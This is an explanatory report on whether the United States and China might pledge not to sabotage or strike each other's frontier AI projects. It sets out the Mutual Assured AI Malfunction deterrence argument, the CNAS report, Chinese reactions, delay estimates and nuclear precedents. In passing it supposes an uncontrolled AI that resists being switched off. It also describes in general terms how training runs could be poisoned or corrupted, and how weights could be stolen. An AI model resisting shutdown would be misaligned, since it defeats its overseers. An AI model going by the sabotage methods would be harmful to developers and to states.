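# Mutual restraint against sabotaging or striking rival states' AI data centers and projects

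## What would states promise not to do?

A non-sabotage pledge is a state's declared promise not to sabotage or strike another state's frontier AI projects. A frontier AI project is an effort to build artificial intelligence at or beyond the current limit of capability, including its staff, software, chips and data centers. Sabotage is deliberate damage, disruption or corruption by hacking, insiders or physical means. A strike is an attack with missiles, drones, bombs or other physical force. Most discussion of the idea concerns the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both nuclear-armed.

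In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, Michael Mazarr suggests that the U.S. and Chinese governments could formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. The question arose because of an opposing proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which a group of strategists put forward in 2025. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses bombing Chinese data centers as a last and most dangerous option. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) TechRadar's article about the report, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, mentions that Iran hit commercial data centers belonging to Amazon in 2026.

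### How a frontier model is made, and where a rival could interfere

AI development depends on computing capacity, or compute. An earlier CNAS report (2025) describes it as specialized chips in very large data centers, which supply the power to train, enhance and deploy models. These chips, also called accelerators, carry out enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. A rival could disrupt the factories that make them or tamper with a shipment before it reaches the developer.

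The chips then go into a data center with cooling equipment, fast cables and an electricity supply. Kyle Chan reported in written testimony to a US House committee in 2026 that American data centers were reaching gigawatt scale and deploying hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so a data center that size is hard to hide. It also depends on substations, power lines and cooling equipment that may stand outside its fence, so an attacker who could not reach the chips might still cut the power.

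An attacker can also tamper with the training data without entering the building, because much of it is text from the open internet. In one form of data poisoning, the attacker plants material online, hoping that the developer will collect it and that the finished model will behave badly as a result.

The training run itself is the weeks or months of computation that turn chips and data into a model. A model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and at the outset these are random, so that the model produces gibberish. The software shows it a batch of text, has it predict each next word, and computes one number, the loss, which grows as the predictions get worse. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

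new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

A training run repeats this step a great many times. The chips all work on the same model and must keep pooling their results, so a fault in some of them can hold up the rest. Engineers save copies of the weights at intervals and can return to the last good copy after a crash, so malicious software that stops a run is a nuisance, possibly an expensive one. Software that introduces small arithmetic errors without stopping the run may do more harm, because the saved copies will contain the errors too.

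After the main training run, developers usually train the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples and on tasks with graded results. This stage, called post-training, can take far less compute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that large training runs may be fairly easy to sabotage, but that if a dangerous ability needs only a little post-training on an existing model, other states might get no warning and have nothing obvious to attack. The paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI.

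Training produces the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An intruder might delete or alter the weights, or copy them and leave the owner's model working. To answer users, the finished model runs on data-center chips of the same general kind used in training, and it remains exposed to hackers, insiders and bombs for as long as it is in service.

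### The simplest version and its variants

Each state would promise not to damage, disrupt or corrupt the other's frontier AI projects, and not to order or help anyone else to do so. The second part is included because governments can act through contractors, criminal hackers or an ally's intelligence service. Both states could still build as fast as they liked and harden their own data centers. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the promise would also allow spying that only copies information and refusals to sell chips, although a government targeted by either might disagree.

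A state can make the promise alone. Mazarr suggests that the United States could adopt such a commitment as formal doctrine, which would not require China's agreement. A unilateral pledge is quick to make but guarantees nothing in return. In a mutual pledge, each side makes the same promise to the other. A conditional pledge holds only while a stated condition is met. "We will refrain as long as you refrain" is ordinary reciprocity. "We will refrain as long as your AI stays below a certain level" is also a threat to attack above that level, so it brings back some of the danger the promise was supposed to remove.

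States would also have to decide whether the pledge applies in wartime. A pledge limited to peacetime would rule out covert hacking between states that are not fighting, as well as a surprise strike that starts a war. It would lapse once war had begun for some other reason, such as a conflict over Taiwan. A pledge that also held in wartime would be much more restrictive, since a commander might have to spare a data center that was helping the enemy choose targets. Governments seem unlikely to accept a wartime pledge without exceptions, and those exceptions could easily be so broad that the pledge would restrain little.

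Choosing what to protect is difficult. Limiting the pledge to frontier projects would keep it close to its purpose, but someone would have to decide which projects qualify. The same chips can train a new model one month and serve ordinary customers the next, and a satellite photograph will not show which they are doing. Protecting every AI facility would avoid that problem, but it would also shelter many military computers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. A pledge that named only data centers would still allow interference with the power supply and with chip manufacturing, both of which Barnett and Scher list as ways states might sabotage each other.

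Some data centers are also outside the country that uses them. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centers abroad, which Washington moved to restrict in November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American companies also build overseas, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. A promise that covers only a rival's territory would leave out these sites. If the promise covers a rival's projects wherever they run, a single building in a third country might hold both protected and unprotected machines.

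Last, the pledge could cover digital acts, physical acts or both. Barnett and Scher describe a possible ladder of escalation that starts with cyberattacks and the poisoning of models and ends with the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. Banning only physical destruction would be simplest, because an explosion is hard to mistake for a software fault. But it would still allow the acts that a cautious government is more likely to try. TechRadar quotes the CNAS author, Jacob Stokes, as reasoning that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and a state that agrees will be reluctant to give them up. A ban on digital acts alone would forbid hacking a data center but still allow a missile strike on it, so the practical choice is between banning strikes alone and banning both.

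### A declaration is not a treaty

A declaratory pledge is a public statement by a government about what it will or will not do. One example is China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. It normally defines its terms and specifies when it takes effect and how a party may leave. Some treaties also set up inspections. In the United States, the Senate must consent to a treaty by a two-thirds majority, whereas a president can make a declaratory pledge, or withdraw a predecessor's, in an afternoon.

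A government can bind itself legally through a public statement. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had meant to bind itself. A government that wanted to stay free to change its policy would therefore word its declarations carefully, and most policy declarations are worded this way.

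Two governments can also make the same statement at the same time, a middle option between a unilateral declaration and a treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did this in 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither side had made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

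A non-sabotage pledge could borrow that form, but probably not all of that logic. A state has reason to keep machines out of its own nuclear launch decisions whatever its rival does. Its reasons for leaving a rival's data centers alone are more mixed. It may fear escalation, or retaliation against its own data centers, but its restraint benefits the rival first. Such a pledge would probably depend more on reciprocity than the 2024 statement did. Mazarr, who favors the commitments, concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem on their own, and he treats the commitments as a baseline for further confidence-building measures.

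### Conduct towards a rival, or limits on one's own AI

Most proposals for agreements on advanced AI ask states to limit what they build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a thorough example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training. The caps would be set in FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the parties would check compliance by tracking chips and verifying how their owners use them. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

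A non-sabotage pledge does not limit training runs or open data centers to inspectors. A state could comply fully while developing AI as fast as it can. This makes the pledge easier to accept, but it also means the pledge does not directly address the danger of the AI itself. Barnett and Scher make a related point about a broader commitment. They write that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive strategic advantage over each other, both might still rush recklessly to superintelligence for economic reasons.

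The two kinds of promise also differ in how visible a violation is. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues against signing limits on AI development because outsiders can't tell a compliant research program from one that breaks the rules, so a state that complies would fall behind one that cheats. Breaking a non-sabotage pledge means damaging someone else's property. The victim can examine the damaged machines, though it may still struggle to tell an attack from an accident or to identify the attacker.

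### Has any government made the pledge?

By late November 2026, no government was known to have publicly made such a pledge. The most likely occasions for one were Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's three meetings that year, but coverage of them describes understandings about AI without mentioning sabotage of AI projects.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After the Washington summit in September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they had agreed to a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. Either government might use such a mechanism to ask the other about a suspicious data center failure, but it would not forbid either of them from causing one.

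The Shenzhen meeting in November produced something closer to a rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. (He said "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.) That limits how each state runs its own forces but does not protect the other's data centers. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary of the talks included a general promise of greater cooperation on AI.

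Chinese state media have objected to the idea of strikes. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a Global Times editorial on the CNAS report, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". But the newspaper was protesting that China had been named as a target, which does not commit Beijing to spare American facilities.

Silence in the official texts is weak evidence that states have given no private assurances about data centers. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding Bessent described appeared in no written statement from the talks; he disclosed it in a television interview. A private assurance would not be a declaratory pledge, however, because allies, military planners and the companies that own the data centers could not rely on a promise they had never heard of.

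## Why do some strategists want to keep the threat of sabotage?

The best-known case for keeping the threat is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who coined the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. A few months earlier, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued against such programs because they expected rivals to detect one and stop it before it succeeded.

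They have little more faith in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want some of the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They conclude that an agreement on AI will not hold without some threat of force. The threat they have in mind is sabotage, so in their view a state that renounced it would be giving up its means of enforcement.

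### The argument for MAIM

Suppose a state learns that its rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the AI, which might then pursue aims its developers never intended and resist attempts to switch it off. The damage would spread beyond the rival's borders. Or the rival might keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. An AI that could find hidden submarines or guide interceptors to incoming missiles might make another country's nuclear weapons useless. In both cases the first state has reason to fear for its survival, so it can decide to act without working out which is more likely.

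A state may also feel that it has little time. Hendrycks and his co-authors ask readers to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research as well as the best human scientists and much faster. Even if they only sped up progress tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt suggest that the first nation with such an AI could have a growing lead in both attack and defense. A state that waited for proof might be unable to do anything about that lead.

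Some strategists believe that states will disable a rival's threatening AI project before it is finished, and that a government that expects this has less reason to start one. In their view, no treaty is necessary as long as both sides understand this.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats this as a forecast of how great powers will behave, and breaks it down into three claims and two conclusions. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) A forecast of this kind depends on how a frightened government would weigh one danger against another. A rough calculation makes the choice clearer. Let p be the probability that the rival's project, if left alone, ends in catastrophe for the state that is watching. Let s be the probability that an attack would stop the project, and w the probability that the attack would start a nuclear war. If the war would be about as bad as the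 catastrophe, attacking makes the state safer only when

p × s > w

With p at 10 percent and s at 50 percent, the attack is worth the risk only if the chance of nuclear war is below 5 percent. Software that quietly spoils a training run could well meet that condition, but a missile strike on the Chinese or American mainland might not. Nobody knows how to measure p, so two advisers with the same intelligence reports could reach opposite conclusions.

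History supports the forecast only in part, because states that have used force to stop a rival's weapons program have mostly done so against weaker rivals. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of these three countries had nuclear weapons or was a great power. The United States let the Soviet Union build its bomb in the 1940s. It also considered attacking China's nuclear program before the first Chinese test in 1964, when China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and decided against it. Hendrycks and his co-authors would probably answer that superintelligence is a greater danger than one more nuclear power. That may be true, but a government would have to believe it before superintelligence was built.

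### The ladder from espionage to strikes

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that wants to stop a rival starts with espionage. Its intelligence agencies find out where the rival trains its models, who works on them and how far the work has progressed. The spying does no damage, but the state learns what to attack.

Covert sabotage comes next. An insider, perhaps one being blackmailed by a foreign agency, could tamper with training data, model weights, or production at a chip factory. Hackers could interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. These strategists compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. They also point out that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. A developer whose model turned out badly might spend months looking for its own mistake.

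If this does not work, the state can turn to open cyberattacks, for instance on cooling systems or nearby power plants. The developer would know at once that it had been attacked, even if it could not prove who was responsible. The next step would be strikes on the data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that some leaders may consider strikes if everything else fails, but they think strikes will probably be unnecessary. Beyond strikes, a state could threaten things unrelated to AI, and the dispute would become a general confrontation between two armed powers.

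Secrecy makes sabotage safer to carry out but also makes it a poor deterrent. A government that believes its engineers made a mistake will fix the mistake and try again. It will be deterred only if it suspects an attack or already knows that its rivals are ready to launch one.

### Measures to keep deterrence stable

These strategists think the arrangement needs active upkeep, and they recommend several ways to keep it from escalating into war. One is for governments to tell each other the steps of the escalation ladder. If Washington knows that Beijing would answer a bid for dominance by disabling data centers, it is less likely to mistake the resulting blackout for the start of an invasion. The strategists want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. But a government can't reveal exactly how it would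 break into a data center, because the owner would then fix the flaw.

Another recommendation is to build large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. This is practical for training, when no users are waiting for a response, but less convenient for serving customers, who notice delays. Remote sites would limit the harm if deterrence failed, but for the same reason they could make a president more willing to order a strike.

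The third measure is transparency. States need to be able to tell a project to build superintelligence from a data center that runs chatbots, or they might attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out some of these inspections, examining code on site and reporting only whether the developer was keeping to agreed limits. A human inspector would be more likely to learn trade secrets. They acknowledge that the idea of AI inspectors is speculative.

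They also want data centers to remain vulnerable. Under MAIM, a well-protected data center threatens peace because it might let its owner finish the AI race undisturbed. A developer could try to bury its computers deep underground, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened. Even a rumor of such a project might cause alarm, so they favor understandings not to build fortified data centers. A non-sabotage pledge, by contrast, would let both states harden their data centers as much as they liked.

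Finally, these strategists want to prevent smuggling of advanced chips to terrorists and rogue states, because deterrence works only on people who care about the consequences. They would prefer a few cautious governments to control the most dangerous AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a description of where the great powers already stand, or soon will, and say they are not calling for attacks. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have since defended the idea against critics. The paper's central argument is indeed descriptive, but the paper also suggests that states improve their ability to disable AI projects with cyberattacks, so that they will not have to use missiles. A government that followed this advice would search for weaknesses in a rival's data centers in peacetime, and might place malicious software there in advance. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states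 to keep the means of attacking and to let their rivals know it. A non-sabotage pledge would withdraw that threat, even though states would still have the means to carry it out.

### The analogy with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM deliberately echoes MAD, mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could expect to survive a nuclear war it started. Hendrycks and his co-authors think most parts of this arrangement have a counterpart in AI.

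| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Make a bid for dominance through AI |
| What happens if it does | Its rival destroys its cities | Its rival disables its AI project |
| Why it believes the threat | Some of the rival's weapons would survive any attack | Data centers, software and staff are hard to protect |
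| How both sides stay vulnerable | The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses | Understandings not to fortify data centers |
| How they limit deaths | Missile silos far from large cities | Data centers in remote places |
| How they watch each other | Unarmed surveillance flights under the Open Skies Treaty | Inspections of data centers |

The authors do not think MAIM would replace nuclear deterrence. The United States and China would each be vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons and to attacks on its AI projects at the same time.

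The comparison between MAIM and MAD is weakest on timing. Under MAD, a state retaliates after its rival has launched missiles, which satellites and radar can detect, but under MAIM it has to act before the rival has done any harm, based on a judgment about what a computer program will soon be able to do. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* ("Adviser to Obama"), a Bulgarian news report on the debate, points out that nuclear weapons are physical objects with observable and measurable properties, whereas AGI is still hypothetical. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Mazarr, at RAND, would rather have both governments rule out such preemption.

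Sabotage is also a much milder penalty than nuclear war. A leader who starts a nuclear war may lose the country, while one whose AI project is sabotaged loses money and time and can start again with better security. Some leaders would risk sabotage if the prize looked large enough. But a threat to break a rival's computers is easier to believe than a threat to destroy its nation over a research program, because a state might be willing to carry it out.

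### What the CNAS report recommends

*Superpowers and AGI* is by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the Indo-Pacific security program at CNAS. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how the United States and China would behave. He considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. He makes no prediction about whether AGI will arrive, though several press reports said he considers it inevitable.

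Sabotage becomes tempting for a country that has fallen behind, which Stokes calls the "laggard state". In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the website Futurism, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes as saying that such a country could send people to infiltrate the leader's AI project or use hackers to attack its systems. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not lead to large-scale retaliation because states have come to treat such attacks, to some extent, as normal conduct short of war. States do tolerate a good deal of spying and some disruption, but it is less clear that they would tolerate an attack on their most valuable technology when it was about to produce its benefits.

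The laggard could also bomb the data centers. Stokes observes that conventional weapons would be enough to destroy them, and he discusses strikes both before and after China reaches AGI. US agencies would have to work out which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. TechRadar quotes him as writing that, of all the options, this one would "carry the most escalation risk". He adds that it would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed in their dealings with each other. But Dir.bg complains that the report does not consider how China would probably respond. If that is right, the gap is serious, because the case for or against a strike depends largely on China's response.

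None of the report's nine recommendations is for bombing. The closest is an exercise in which officials would act out a crisis over Chinese AGI to see when and how Washington might intervene. Stokes is more definite about theft, and wants the United States to be prepared to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first. He also wants Washington to develop a way to track the resources going into AGI and the performance of leading systems, and to create diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China.

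Much of this was missing from the headlines. TechRadar's began "Bomb Chinese data centers". OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that refers to the strikes as a "recommendation". Wilkins's headline, which used the phrase "time to consider", was more accurate. At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. So he was asking the government to prepare for the decision, without telling it what to decide. A planner in Beijing might not be reassured by this distinction, because preparations for a possible strike look much like preparations for an intended one.

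Stokes's report also gives reasons to doubt that an attack would be worthwhile. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to put it to use at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives, and might fail. AGI might also arrive gradually, or without outsiders noticing, leaving no obvious moment to intervene. And he doubts that China's AI community is as devoted to reaching AGI as Silicon Valley is. These points weaken the fear of domination on which MAIM partly rests. They do not refute it, since Hendrycks and his co-authors are mainly worried about superintelligence, which would be far more powerful than an AI that merely matched people. But they do suggest that a government that struck at the first sign of AGI would take an enormous risk to prevent something that might not give its rival a decisive advantage.

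The exercise also suggests that the United States had not yet decided when it would act. If so, Beijing could not have known what would prompt the United States to act, and the common knowledge that MAIM requires did not exist in August 2026, at least on the American side.

### The Chinese reply

The report caused some anger in China. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), the headline of an article on the portal China.com, calls the idea extremely reckless and accuses the think tank of proposing military strikes on Chinese data centers. The article's summary is more accurate and refers only to open discussion of such strikes.

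The September Global Times editorial that compared such talk to terrorism also warns that extreme ideas could pass from CNAS into official US policy. It notes that Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, was among the think tank's founders, and that CNAS has long advised the US government on China. The worry is reasonable, because people in Washington often move between think tanks and government. But the editorial overreaches when it treats Stokes's phrase about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that his report was meant to influence policy. Stokes was describing how policymakers should learn about AI, as an earlier generation had learned about nuclear weapons.

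Global Times and some American critics agree on the danger of war. The editorial notes that both countries have nuclear weapons. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers because of how someone might use them in the future. His objection also applies to MAIM, since any attack meant to prevent superintelligence has to come before it exists.

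MAIM's supporters hope that a threat makes the other side more cautious. But Global Times responded with defiance. It declared that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed and accused Washington of moving from a contest over rules to fantasies of force. A newspaper's public anger is poor evidence of what Chinese officials would do in private, and the paper was reacting to a think tank, not to a warning from the US government. Still, its response shows how easily one side can mistake a deterrent threat for a plan to attack.

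The editorial also warns that the global digital order will collapse once governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a "strategic threat". That argument would apply to Chinese sabotage as much as to American sabotage. The editorial proposes open international cooperation on AI instead.

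## How far could sabotage set back an AI project?

A state that pledges not to sabotage a rival's AI project gives up a way of slowing that rival. How much it gives up depends on how long sabotage would delay the project. The evidence on this is thin, with no well-documented case of one state derailing another's frontier AI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that states could not eliminate a rival's AI program at all, and calls it unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed. Estimates of the delay have to be based on how quickly a country could replace its chips, or on what happened when states attacked nuclear programs.

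### The arithmetic of lost chips

Suppose a country's compute grows by a factor g each year and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If the country then grows at the same rate from whatever survives, the delay is the time it needs to get back to where it was:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − f)) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, losing half of it sets a project back about nine months, and losing nine-tenths sets it back about two and a half years. An attacker who wanted a five-year delay would have to destroy 99 percent of the compute.

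The formula assumes that a country with fewer chips also adds fewer, as might happen if developers paid for new chips with income from old ones. But if the chip factories are unharmed and someone keeps paying, new chips will arrive on the original schedule and soon outnumber the lost ones. If the rival needs 2.5 times its present compute for its next model, and would have had that much in a year without the sabotage, the delay is only ln(1 + f/2.5) ÷ ln(2.5) years.

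| Share of compute destroyed | Delay if growth restarts from the surviving chips | Delay if new chips arrive on the original schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 2 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 4 months |
| 99% | 5 years | 4 months |

The large difference between the columns comes entirely from what happens to the supply of new chips. If chip production stopped for two years, the rival would be about two years late even if it lost no data centers.

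Both columns leave out several things that would shorten the delay, including theft. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher and critic of MAIM, argues that stolen models could keep China competitive with the United States even if its own industry fell behind (Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*). A state that had lost its data centers might likewise run a stolen model on its remaining chips. It might not need to steal one if its developer had kept a copy of its own model's weights in another city. The state could also import chips or rent computing power abroad.

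Better algorithms would also speed recovery, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they cut it to a third each year, the country's effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and by the first formula, losing nine-tenths of its chips would set the country back about 14 months. This estimate is probably too optimistic for the country under attack, since its researchers need chips to test their ideas and would have fewer of them.

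Repeated attacks would lengthen the delay. Under the first formula, an attacker could hold a rival's compute at its present level indefinitely by destroying half of it every nine months, but by then the two countries would be at war.

### A model of attacks on compute

A more detailed computer model combines several of these effects. It starts with a milestone, such as superintelligence, and an estimate of the "effective compute" needed to reach it, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. It projects American and Chinese compute from a forecast of global growth and data on existing clusters. China begins with about 14 percent of the world's AI compute and has about 9 percent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that imports, smuggling and remote access become harder. The model then removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the milestone arrives.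 In the model, losing chips also slows the discovery of better algorithms.

A single round of strikes on data centers causes little delay. Even if it destroys 90 percent of a country's compute, new chips soon make up most of the loss (right-hand column of the table). Attacks on chip production can cause nearly ten times as much delay, but only if they come early. By the time powerful AI has made the danger obvious, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both data centers and chip production stays useful for longer. The longest delays come from a campaign that destroys 90 percent of the existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month.

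The author estimates that, overall, extensive attacks on compute would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In his scenarios, an attack during the last year before superintelligence never delays it by more than three years. This is awkward for a government that wants proof before acting, because an attack is most effective early, when there is least evidence to justify it.

The country under attack could also recover some of the lost time by nationalizing its surviving chips. In the model, the government can give 90 percent of these chips, and of all later additions, to the leading AI company, which uses them only for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip production. After a weaker attack, the company could even have more chips than before. For example, if it started with a fifth of the country's compute and an attack destroyed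 70 percent of the total, it would receive nine-tenths of the remainder. That is 27 percent of the original total, or about a third more than it had before the attack. Other companies and their customers would have far fewer chips.

However, nationalization counts as a recovery only if the attack caused it. A government that believed superintelligence was a year away might take over the chips anyway, in which case an attack would only leave the national project with fewer of them. The author thinks the same fears that would lead one state to attack would lead the other to nationalize.

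The range of one to five years depends heavily on the author's assumptions. He expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically, which would let a damaged project catch up fast. If that effect is weaker than he expects, lost chips would matter for longer. He also assumes that the country keeps building as planned, but investors and insurers might refuse to pay for data centers under foreign air attack, although the government could step in. He counts only the loss of compute, not harm to staff or corrupted software.

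A delay of a year or two could still matter a great deal if the attacker was only months behind, or used the time to negotiate. But the author doubts the time would be well spent, since the victim would probably move its AI work into fortified military sites and worry more about the attacker than about safety.

### A few large sites or many small ones

A developer that lost a gigawatt-scale data center would lose a large part of its capacity at once. Builders like large sites because chips can pool their results most easily when they are close together.

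A country's total compute is harder to destroy. In the model, an attacker would have to hit several dozen data centers and chip plants to delay a rival by several years. Some of those sites would contain several buildings that needed separate attacks. A government that did this to a nuclear-armed country could hardly present it as a limited warning.

The two countries would also be giving up different things. China would have more to destroy because the United States has much more compute, and Chinese forces are less able to reach across the Pacific. Attacking the chip factories that serve American companies would also damage China's own supply. The model's author considers a preemptive Chinese strike almost infeasible. If he is right, China would give up little by promising not to bomb American data centers, but it might give up more by promising not to hack them.

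Developers could make strikes harder still by spreading their chips over more sites. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose an AI race, expect that better ways of training across distant sites will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for advancing frontier AI (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Algorithms and hardware would keep improving in the meantime. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI development but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

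Spreading a project across many sites protects it less against hackers than against physical attack. Twenty sites that run the same software may share the same flaw, and each extra copy of the model weights gives hackers another chance to steal them.

### What happened to sabotaged nuclear programs

Wartime attacks on data centers in the Gulf and on networks in Ukraine offer some evidence about damage and repair. Nuclear programs are a closer comparison because, like AI projects, they were expensive national efforts that a rival wanted to stop before they were finished.

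On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but also set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Until the raid, Iraq's efforts had been "directionless and disorganized" (Braut-Hegghammer, quoted in an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college). Ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

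Some scholars doubt that the raid gained any time. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that it did not substantially delay the Iraqi program and may have hastened it. Skeptics point out that the reactor was poorly designed for making plutonium, and that inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. The dispute may never be settled, because nobody can know how the program would have developed without the raid. But Iraq's response suggests that a state whose AI project is attacked may start again with more determination and in greater secrecy.

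Stuxnet is the best-known case of digital sabotage. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, where they spun uranium gas at high speed to increase the share of the type of uranium that a bomb needs. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought Stuxnet could be the reason. They were cautious because centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, though not usually in such numbers.

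Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program varied. Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011) reported in *Stuxnet virus sets back Iran's clock* that the worm appeared to have destroyed about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, and that the head of Israel's Mossad and the US secretary of state each believed Iran's efforts had fallen several years behind. Those two officials were describing the whole program, which also faced sanctions. Ralph Langner, one of the first experts to analyze the code, thought a two-year setback possible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*.

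The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright and his colleagues worked, gave a lower estimate in early 2011. It counted about 1,000 broken centrifuges and 9,000 in place. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes the institute's conclusion that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay" the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Iran Times adds that the institute thought destroying centrifuges by cyberattack might be harder than commonly assumed. The institute also noted that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, so 1,000 was a serious loss. The United States and China could replace broken equipment more easily than Iran could. By the first formula above, a country that lost a ninth of its chips would need less than seven weeks to recover.

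Stuxnet may be a better guide to what happens when an attacker corrupts a training run. The Iranians were slow to learn why their centrifuges were failing, and AI developers might be just as slow to diagnose a corrupted run. But once they found the cause, they could go back to an earlier copy of the weights, whereas a shattered centrifuge has to be replaced.

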